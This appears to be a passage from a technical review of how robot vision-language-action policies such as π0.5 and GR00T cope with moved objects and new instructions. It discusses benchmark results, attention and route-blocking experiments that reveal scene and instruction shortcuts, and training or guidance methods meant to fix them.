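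The seven policies had success rates of 79% to 97% without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. π0.5 had the highest rate in both conditions, at 97.0% and 62.7%. Covering part of the image reduced success the most, to an average of 33% of the undisturbed rate. False readings of the gripper's position reduced it to 39% of that rate, and delayed commands to 48%. Extra objects had the smallest effect, reducing it to 78%.

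The overall drop is hard to interpret. Saving the images as JPEG files at quality 90, a change most people would not notice, seems to have lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74.5%. Eighteen of the 22 disturbances had nearly the same effect at their mildest, with success rates between 68% and 76%. π0.5 also did better with five extra objects in the scene than with one. Such large and similar drops from mild disturbances suggest that the disturbed rollouts may have differed from the undisturbed ones in some way besides the listed change. Comparing mild disturbances with strong ones avoids most of this problem, because any such difference would probably affect both. The table gives π0.5's success rates in per cent.

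| Disturbance | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image out of focus | 72.5 | 27.0 | 0 |
| Motion blur | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| 10, 20 or 40% of the image covered | 62.0 | 45.0 | 21.5 |
| Camera turned by up to 5, 10 or 15° and shifted by up to 1, 3 or 5 cm | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| False gripper position, typically by 1, 3 or 5 cm | 68.5 | 48.0 | 31.0 |
| Commands delayed by 1, 3 or 5 steps | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 |
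| Shadows | 74.0 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| 1, 3 or 5 extra objects | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 |

π0.5 does clearly worse as blur, hidden parts of the image and wrong positions become more severe, while shadows make no difference. Another of the seven policies, TBD-VLA, scored about 65% at all three strengths of motion blur, so the tasks are still possible when the blur is strong.

LIBERO-MOR never moves the target object, so a policy that had only learned to go to L could in principle do well on it. A policy that pursued the object could still fail because it couldn't see. The benchmark is useful for deciding whether a robot needs a second camera or a faster connection, but it provides little evidence of what the robot is trying to reach.

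### Do newer models do better?

*LoopVLA* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for older and newer models on LIBERO-Plus. None of the models had further training on the altered scenes. Qwen3OFT is a baseline built on Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, all changes | Camera | Starting pose | Objects added or moved |
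|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 28.5 |
| π0 | 94.1 | 53.6 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 |
| π0.5 | 95.1 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 50.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3OFT | 94.9 | 68.8 | 45.6 | 55.0 | 72.4 |

π0.5, the newer model, scores only one point higher than π0 on standard LIBERO but eleven points higher under changed conditions. Nearly all of that eleven-point gain comes from handling changes to the camera and the starting pose better. Success with added or moved objects, the category that most directly tests whether a policy follows the object, rose by only about four points, and π0.5 did much worse than π0 with noisy images (53.2% compared with 79.0%). Shen and colleagues were promoting their own model, which scored about the same as π0.5, so they had little reason to overstate the other models' performance.

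The 2026 models in LIBERO-MOR don't stand out either. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 fell from 95.0% to 57.4%, a slightly larger drop than π0.5's. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 survey, lists a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google announced in November 2026 for general-purpose robotics. None of the benchmarks described here included it.

### Reaching the right object and then failing

An arm that knocks over the right cup and an arm that goes to the wrong one both count as failures in a success rate. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, separated these two kinds of failure using 50 simulated tasks based on scenes from the Bridge V2 dataset. The tasks include objects absent from that dataset, unusual pairings such as a carrot on a sponge, reworded instructions and distracting objects. For each task, they ran every policy three times from each of 24 arrangements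 of the scene.

They counted an "intention" as correct if the gripper came within a small distance of the right object at any moment. They also recorded whether it grasped the object and whether the robot finished the task. The figures are percentages averaged over all categories.

| Policy | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, trained on Bridge V2 only | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
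| π0, pretrained on many robots, then on Bridge V2 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo Base | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |

Both versions of π0 started from a pretrained vision-language model. Octo, which did not, approached the right object much less often. Fang and colleagues conclude that vision-language pretraining gives a policy a general idea of what to do but doesn't make its movements reliable.

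Unfamiliar scenes aren't the main reason for the gap between how often the policy approaches the right object and how often it finishes the task. On the original tasks, the π0 with robot pretraining approached the right object in 99.0% of episodes and finished 47.6%, a gap of 51 points, compared with 54 across the whole set. The policy was already clumsy on these familiar tasks, and changes made it somewhat clumsier, with the share of correct approaches that ended in success falling from 48% to 36%.

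Policies generally picked up a Coke can, which Bridge V2 lacks, more often than a carrot, which is common there, so familiarity did not determine how well they grasped an object. But changing only the object's destination could shift the grasping rate by up to 40 percentage points, although the grasp itself should have been the same. The network therefore seems to have learned whole episodes, in which the start of the movement depends on where it will end, rather than grasping as a separate skill.

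The measure of intention is also easy to satisfy. An arm that brushes past the carrot on its way to something else gets credit for it, and many of the scenes contain only the object and its destination, so there is little else to approach. The harder scenes are more informative, such as one where the instruction called the carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable while a toy bunny sat on the table. When scenes combined this kind of indirect wording with a distractor, the pretrained π0 approached the right object in only 38.9% of episodes, compared with 89.5% for indirect wording alone and 82.9% for distractors alone.

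Even so, these policies were much better at finding the object than the ones in LIBERO-PRO. They had trained on a large and varied collection of demonstrations, while the LIBERO policies had trained on scenes in which the objects stayed in the same places. Reaching for the right object and then fumbling the grasp is weaker evidence against goal pursuit than closing the gripper on an empty patch of table.

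### Tests on real robots

Physical Intelligence has tested π0.5 in homes absent from its training data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink. The company reports that performance in new homes rose with the number of homes in the training set and, at about 100 homes, came close to that of a comparison model trained in the test homes. If so, the remaining failures had more to do with the difficulty of the chores than with the unfamiliarity of the homes. This fits the company's ablation, in which π0.5 did far worse in unfamiliar cases when trained without recordings from many other places.

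The best evidence that a cloned policy can cope with new surroundings is a test in new homes, but it comes from the developer. The furniture, lighting, crockery and positions of objects all change together in a new home, so the test can't show which changes the policy handles well. Homes also have a lot in common. Plates tend to be on a counter near the sink, so a policy that had learned to look there would usually find them.

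Toyota Research Institute ran a more controlled study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its "large behaviour models" are instruction-following diffusion policies trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks recorded by the institute. The researchers fine-tuned these models on single tasks and compared them with policies trained from scratch on the same task. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots in random order, and the people running the trials did not know which policy was in control. Each comparison used 50 rollouts per policy and condition on real robots, and 200 in simulation.

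For tasks in the pretraining data, the table shows in how many the fine-tuned model was better by a statistically reliable margin.

| Setting | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Real robot | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

In simulation, broad pretraining helped most when conditions changed. The real trials don't show the same pattern, but they could easily have been too small to reveal it. With success rates near 50%, a true difference of 15 percentage points would usually go undetected in 50 rollouts per policy but usually show up in 200. Across the real tasks combined, the fine-tuned model was reliably better under both usual and changed conditions.

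Even the pretrained models succeeded less often on most tasks when conditions changed. The researchers made the tasks hard enough to aim for success rates of about 50%, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the rates themselves. Each result comes from a single trained network, so the statistics also leave out variation between training runs.

One failure in simulation resembles Cowling's motionless arms. In a task that involved turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model stayed in its starting pose throughout 89 of 200 rollouts under usual conditions, but this did not happen under changed conditions. Changing the scene can evidently prevent a policy's failures as well as cause them.

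The Toyota results also conflict with those of Fang and colleagues, who found that π0 did worse with robot pretraining than without it. The two teams used different models, data and tasks, so pretraining on many robots may help only when the recordings suit the task and the fine-tuning goes well.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) gave up control over test conditions to get more variety. Evaluators at seven universities and research institutes, all using the DROID robot arm, chose their own tasks and scenes and compared seven general-purpose policies in pairs, in more than 600 episodes. Atreya and colleagues report that this ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests at one site. Developers also can't as easily tune a policy to tests that outsiders devise. But a ranking only compares policies, so even the best one might still go to the wrong place when a cup moves.

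Gao and colleagues ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering 14 of the 22 kinds of change in their taxonomy. Some trials used the robot from the Bridge V2 dataset, and others used ALOHA 2, a two-armed system with thousands of hours of demonstrations. One of their main findings was that openly available VLAs often struggled when the instruction changed, despite pretraining on text from the internet.

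### Do simulated tests exaggerate the failure?

The low scores on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus might reflect the fine-tuning more than the model. A model trained on many robots and rooms is fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations in which the objects hardly move, so it learns where the objects are. The home tests support this explanation, since they used π0.5, the same model whose success rate fell to 38% or less in LIBERO-PRO when objects were moved.

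Simulators can cause failures that don't reflect the policy. Toyota's researchers found two tasks in which every policy did better on the real robot than in simulation. In one, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator may have stopped the rollouts too early. When they cut the real rollouts off at the same point, the success rate was similarly low, as in simulation. The test, rather than the policy, could also explain the uniform drop under mild disturbances in LIBERO-MOR.

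The failures still matter despite this objection. Fang and colleagues argue that a VLA needs fine-tuning for practical use unless the new task closely resembles its training data. A company that buys a robot for its kitchen will probably record some demonstrations there, with the cups in their usual places, and its data will then have much the same problem as LIBERO's. Xing and colleagues also saw narrow fine-tuning mislead π0 on a real table.

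The collapse in simulation is therefore stronger evidence about narrow fine-tuning than about the limits of large models. Based on the home tests, broad training data probably removes much of the fragility, but those tests don't isolate the effect of moving an object. An experimenter could test that effect in a kitchen new to the robot by putting a plate where plates are never kept, such as on a chair, and asking the robot to put it in the sink.

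## Do these policies pursue the object they are asked for or repeat a familiar movement?

A robot that goes to the sink for a plate when the plate is on a chair may be using the room as a cue to what people usually do there, or the word "plate" as a cue to where plates usually are. Either cue could produce the right movement for years, even if the policy doesn't depend on where the plate is now. Recent experiments separate the two cues by changing the instruction and by intervening inside the network.

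### Why a policy can do without the instruction

Suppose a log pairs one kitchen scene with "pick up the cup" in 95% of episodes and "pick up the spoon" in 5%. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The conditional mutual information I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action for someone who can already see the scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out that it has an upper limit:

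I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. The term subtracted from it is what remains after seeing the action too, and this can't be negative. In the kitchen,

H(ℓ | v) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

If the scene had ten equally common instructions, the limit would be 3.3 bits. With only one, the limit would be zero, and the instruction couldn't improve the predictions.

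Most of the 0.29 bits help only at the start of the reach, because once the arm is heading for the spoon, the image shows which task is under way. For a policy that could see the whole episode so far, 0.29 bits is the limit for the entire episode. That averages about 0.001 bits per step over the 240 steps of the cup episode described at the beginning, so ignoring the instruction increases a network's training loss very little.

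Lian and colleagues tested how well a vision-language-action (VLA) model could do without instructions. They trained one version normally and another with the instruction hidden, then compared their success rates in simulation.

| Tasks | With instruction | Without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
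| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.7 |

The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal share the same arrangement of objects, and a success rate of 9.8% is about what a policy would achieve by picking one of them at random. In the other LIBERO groups, each scene has only one task, so a policy needs little more than the image.

These results show that the scene is often enough to identify the task, but not that a policy with access to the instruction ignores it. The bound limits how much the instruction can improve predictions, but doesn't determine whether the network uses the scene or the instruction. Finding out requires a test in which the scene suggests one task and the instruction specifies another.

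### Two familiar places

*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, by Zhang and colleagues, does this in LIBERO-Object. In their test with moved objects, described earlier, the scene's usual destination and the requested object's training place were the same spot. But their test with new requests used five combinations of scene and request in which the requested object, its training place and the scene's usual target were in three different places. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

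| VLA | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

In the remaining episodes, the gripper closed elsewhere. The first three models mostly went to the scene's usual target, which Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*. The π models mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, an *instruction shortcut*. Across all six models, the gripper first closed on the requested object in 2 of 1,000 episodes.

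The instruction shortcut can be explained in the same way as the scene shortcut, except that the policy ignores the object's position in the image instead of the instruction. Given the instruction ℓ, seeing the position p of the requested object can add at most H(p | ℓ) bits of information about where to reach. If the cup always stood at L, this limit is zero. Giving each scene several tasks would make the policy need the instruction, but it still wouldn't need to locate the object in the image.

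The mix of training tasks might partly explain why the models took different shortcuts. The versions of OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA tested were trained for LIBERO-Object, where the scene alone is enough to identify the task. The π models each used one network for all four task groups, including LIBERO-Goal, where the instruction is necessary. But Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT built for all four groups. When instructed to fetch soup in a scene normally used for fetching cream cheese, it never reached the soup in 50 episodes. The three π models always did, presumably because the soup was where it had been in training. So the network's design or earlier training must also matter.

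### Attention that follows the moved object

The networks in these VLAs divide the image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, and represent each piece as a list of numbers called a token. *Attention* weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name attended to the image patches showing the object.

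In π0.5, attention from an object's name followed the object when it was moved. After a wine bottle was moved, the share of attention from its name that fell on its new position rose from 0 to 30%. Across nine moved objects, attention to the object averaged 6.4 times the average for the image when the instruction named it, and 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In the four other models measured, attention from the object's own name was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the image average.

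All three π models started from the vision-language model PaliGemma, in which name attention also follows moved objects. π0 and π0-FAST had already lost this ability after pretraining on robot data, before fine-tuning on LIBERO. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes π0.5 as using "knowledge insulation", which stops the part that produces actions from altering the vision-language model during training. This may explain why π0.5 differs from the other two, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

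In the test with new requests, π0.5's attention to the requested object was 4.5 times the image average, but the gripper first closed on that object in only 2 of 200 episodes. The arm's behaviour alone would not have revealed that the model could still locate the object. High attention to an object doesn't prove that the object influenced the arm's movement, for the same reason that a probe result doesn't.

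### Blocking one route at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this attention helped to guide the arm by blocking the two routes from instruction to action. Action tokens can attend to image tokens that have already attended to the words, or they can attend to the words directly. Setting a route's attention weights to zero blocks it without changing the image or the instruction.

With moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. Blocking the direct route also cut gripper closes at the training place from 119 to 61 and raised completed tasks from 15 to 81. The 81 completed tasks outnumber the 64 reaches because the count of reaches leaves out two tasks in which a familiar movement could have found the object by chance. With both routes blocked, π0.5 reached the right object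 in only 4 episodes, so the gain from blocking the direct route depended on the image route. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave a similar pattern.

Damage to the network from blocking a route wouldn't explain why performance improved. The policy also still worked in the original scenes with either route blocked, reaching the object in 213 of 250 episodes even without the image route.

Replacing the words on the direct route gives stronger evidence of what that route contributes. In one task, the image tokens received the original request for orange juice while the action tokens received the instruction for a different object. The gripper closed where that other object had been in training in 16 of 50 episodes. It never did so when the action tokens received the original instruction or none. When the image tokens received no instruction, the gripper went to that place in all 50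 episodes if the action tokens received the substituted instruction, compared with 30 if they received none.

The image route therefore carries a goal signal in one of the senses described earlier, because the arm's destination depends on it and it changes with the named object's current position. A second signal, which encodes where the object used to be, overrides it. In training, both signals led to the same movement, so cloning didn't favor one over the other. But the image signal indicates only where an object is. The experiment didn't test whether π0.5 represents the outcome of having the object in the gripper.

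π0 failed for a different reason. Its name attention did not follow moved objects, and blocking the direct route produced no correct reaches at all. Visual feedback may still help with the short moves discussed earlier. In π0.5, the action tokens' attention to the object falls as the gripper gets further away, so feedback may refine a familiar reach without redirecting it.

All these experiments used simulated scenes from LIBERO and policies fine-tuned on LIBERO demonstrations, and the researchers blocked routes only in π0 and π0.5. The gripper's first close also doesn't show whether a policy would later correct itself. The routes don't separate the two signals perfectly, because word tokens on the direct route already contain information from the image and image tokens may carry some memory of the training place.

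### Requests for another object

Real robots show the scene shortcut too. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 in six real scenes, each with several objects within reach. When the instruction named a new target, π0.5 went for that target in 10.8% of trials and for the scene's original target in 80.8%. For GR00T, the figures were 4.2% and 94.2%. Two world-action models showed the same preference in simulation, so learning to predict video evidently doesn't make a policy follow instructions.

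In LIBERO-Object, the π0.5 that Jiang and colleagues tested went for the scene's original target in 86.5% of trials, while the one in Zhang and colleagues' *Seeing Is Not Reaching* mostly went to the requested object's training place. The choice of scenes may explain some of the difference. LIBERO-Object has only two training places for its ten target objects, and when the old and new targets share one, both shortcuts lead to the old target. When the places differ, the instruction shortcut should often lead to a third object, yet Jiang and colleagues' π0.5 went to the old or the new target in 99.5% of trials. Differences in fine-tuning could explain the rest. So it would be wrong to describe either shortcut as a fixed property of π0.5.

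Jiang and colleagues also replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence. π0.5 still completed the original task in 64.9% of LIBERO-Object episodes, but in only 11.7% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. When they replaced only the object names with random nouns, it succeeded in 96.6% and 81.5% of episodes, respectively. The high figure for LIBERO-Goal is surprising because the scene there doesn't reveal the task. Perhaps the remaining words were enough to identify one of ten familiar sentences. An instruction can then work as a label for a recorded movement, without the policy using what its nouns refer to.

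The new instruction changed the network's predicted actions, and probes of its activity could identify the newly requested object, but the arm rarely went to that object. In some cases, attention from the new object's name stayed on the old object, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' measurements. After fine-tuning, the network's activity grouped episodes more by scene and less by object.

Other studies support the idea that instructions retrieve familiar movements. Zhang and colleagues report that *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) redirected π0.5 to another task's object by swapping in the internal signals produced by that task's instruction. They also cite *VLAs Are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Tasks* (Li, 2026) for the view that the instruction selects a movement and vision then adapts it. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*,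 Swann and colleagues redirected reaches by copying image signals, but they also found information about the target's location outside the image tokens, so π0.5 probably represents its target elsewhere too.

### Making the instruction matter in training

One remedy is to change the log so that the instruction can no longer be inferred from the scene. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with *counterfactual labels*, which pair recorded scenes with instructions and actions for things the demonstrator could have done but didn't. Jiang and colleagues cite it as an example from robot navigation. In the kitchen log, adding enough spoon episodes to balance the two tasks would raise the limit on the instruction's usefulness from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, but that alone wouldn't prevent the instruction shortcut.

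LangForce changes the training objective instead. Lian and colleagues add 64 tokens to the network, and the part that produces actions receives information only through them. Each token can draw only on those before it, so their position determines what they contain. After the image and the instruction, they can draw on both. Between the image and the instruction, they contain only visual information. The network trains on both arrangements to predict actions, and in the second arrangement it also tries to maximise

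log p(ℓ | v, Q) − log p(ℓ | v),

where Q stands for the contents of the extra tokens. This rewards them for making the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone. During a rollout, the robot uses only the arrangement that includes the instruction.

Lian and colleagues say the new objective makes actions carry information about the instruction that the image lacks. But in the arrangement that receives the reward, the extra tokens depend only on the image, so they can't contain such information. The reward may instead make them summarise the visual features that matter for the instruction. Success in the simulator SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5% with the extra tokens and the new objective, but only to 57.5% with the tokens alone. On a real arm that had to pick up one of four vegetables, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. With a block whose colour was missing from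 the training data, it rose from 2 to 9 of 30.

APT starts from the same division between what the scene suggests and what the instruction adds, but it first trains the kind of policy that LangForce tries to move away from. In the first stage, the action module learns from images and actions alone, while the vision-language model stays fixed. The instruction is added in the second stage, when the action module trains further and the vision-language model may be trained too. Xu and colleagues argue that an untrained action module would quickly learn to rely on the scene and then damage the vision-language model with misleading updates, while one that already controls the arm well should do less harm.

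In simulated picking and placing with randomly varied layouts, viewpoints and wordings, adding the first stage raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%, even though this stage might be expected to teach the scene shortcut. With unseen objects in unseen surroundings, success rose from 34% to 58%. On a real robot, APT completed 28 of 40 trials with unseen objects, containers and surroundings, compared with 16 for π0.5. The real-robot comparison is less informative about the method, because the two policies use different vision-language models and had different earlier training.

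*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, *task scrubbing*, which makes the scene a less convenient cue. A small classifier is trained to identify the task from the image tokens, while the image-processing part of the network is trained to make it fail. This resembles the adversary that Wen and colleagues used against copying, but it is meant to keep the visual signs of the task changing during training, so that the instruction becomes the more reliable cue, rather than to erase the information. Gerigk and colleagues report that task scrubbing made policies more robust in simulation and on a real robot, and often eliminated the visual shortcut.

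They also found that the choice of vision-language model matters. In a version of the camera test by Xing and colleagues, in which each task had its own viewpoint, SmolVLA showed no shortcut, but replacing its vision-language model with PaliGemma made the policy highly susceptible to one. Blocking attention layer by layer suggested that in early layers, visual information pulled the predicted action towards the task associated with the viewpoint, and that SmolVLA avoided the shortcut because the instruction corrected this in later layers.

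But in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, SmolVLA was one of the models that mostly went to the scene's usual target. So a policy that resists a misleading camera angle may still not follow a new request in a familiar scene.

### Strengthening the route through the image

Zhang and colleagues used their findings about π0.5 to correct the policy without training it. π0.5 generates each action chunk in ten small steps. At each step, the network computes a velocity v, the direction in which to change the chunk. Their method, pathway-separated guidance, computes v with both routes open, again with the main camera's image tokens unable to draw on object names, and a third time with the direct route blocked. Subtracting each blocked version from v gives the effect of one route, written v_g for the image route and v_d for the direct route. The robot then uses

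ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d,

which amplifies the first effect and removes the second. The method needs no information about where the object is, but each prediction takes about half as long again.

When objects were moved in LIBERO-Object, the correction raised reaches to the right object from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. The unmodified policy never reached the moved milk in 50 episodes, while the corrected one reached it in 46. The correction did not change the network's weights, so π0.5 must already have been able to reach the moved milk. The correction's weight of 5 was chosen on tasks that partly overlapped with the test, but reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% in episodes with no overlap.

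The correction works only if the network has a useful signal to amplify. The name "BBQ sauce" did not direct attention to the right bottle, and the method added no reaches for it in the standard test. With π0, the method produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes. Results also depended on how far the target had moved. When LIBERO-Object targets were moved by more than 30 cm, π0.5 reached them in none of 246 episodes without the correction and in 17 with it. In LIBERO-Goal scenes with moves that large, the correction raised reaches from 24% to 50%. Reaches rose to 81% when a push towards the object's true position replaced the network's own signal. In those scenes, at least, a weak or inaccurate signal about the target caused much of the remaining failure.

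### New requests and moved objects

A remedy can make a policy follow new instructions better without helping it find moved objects. Xu and colleagues compared several policies on both problems in LIBERO-PRO. The table gives their success rates in per cent, averaged over the Spatial, Object and Goal groups.

| Policy | Moved object | New request |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25 | 1 |
| LangForce | 8 | 23 |
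| APT, vision-language model fixed | 25 | 23 |
| APT, whole network trained | 32 | 33 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce ties actions so closely to words that the policy neglects the visual information it needs when the layout changes. This would fit the instruction shortcut, but LangForce and π0.5 have different underlying models, and a weaker model could explain LangForce's lower score. A fairer test would train the same model with and without the LangForce objective and compare the two versions after objects are moved.

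Zhang and colleagues ran their own comparison, which includes two other methods, CAG and RSS. CAG, from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), amplifies the difference between the actions predicted with and without the whole instruction. RSS retrains π0.5 and also strengthens the influence of language. The first three columns show how often the policy reached the requested object first, and the last shows its success rate on the usual LIBERO tasks, all in per cent.

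| Policy | Moved object, LIBERO-Object | Moved object, three groups | New request, three groups | Usual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.0 | 62.6 | 44.6 | 96.7 |
| π0.5 with CAG | 26.6 | 61.1 | 47.7 | 87.7 |
| π0.5 with pathway-separated guidance | 52.6 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 95.2 |
| APT | 12.4 | 54.9 | 50.1 | 96.1 |
| RSS | 78.8 | 78.7 | 58.8 | 96.6 |

The Spatial group raises the averages for moved objects because it consists of bowl tasks in which these policies reached the right bowl about 90% of the time. Even so, CAG and APT did better than π0.5 with new requests and slightly worse with moved objects overall. This can happen with CAG because strengthening the whole instruction also strengthens the policy's tendency to reach for where the object was in training. With CAG, the policy reached the moved soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, and most of its first gripper closures were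 on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

RSS improved on both problems, although it too strengthens the instruction as a whole. Its retraining may have had an effect that guidance during a rollout can't have, but the comparison doesn't show what that effect was.

The two comparisons of APT with π0.5 gave different results. Xu and colleagues found that APT had a large advantage with new requests, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured nearly equal success rates of 30.9% and 29.6%. Much of the discrepancy is in π0.5's score, which was only 1% in the earlier table. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes a corrected version of the program that loads LIBERO-PRO, so some published scores may reflect errors in the benchmark.

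New recordings could remove both shortcuts. Suppose someone shuffled five objects among five places before every demonstration, then picked the target at random. Someone who knew only the scene would have 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, and someone who knew only the instruction would have the same uncertainty about where to reach. A policy that relied on the scene alone or the words alone would choose the right place only one time in five, and training would penalise its errors.
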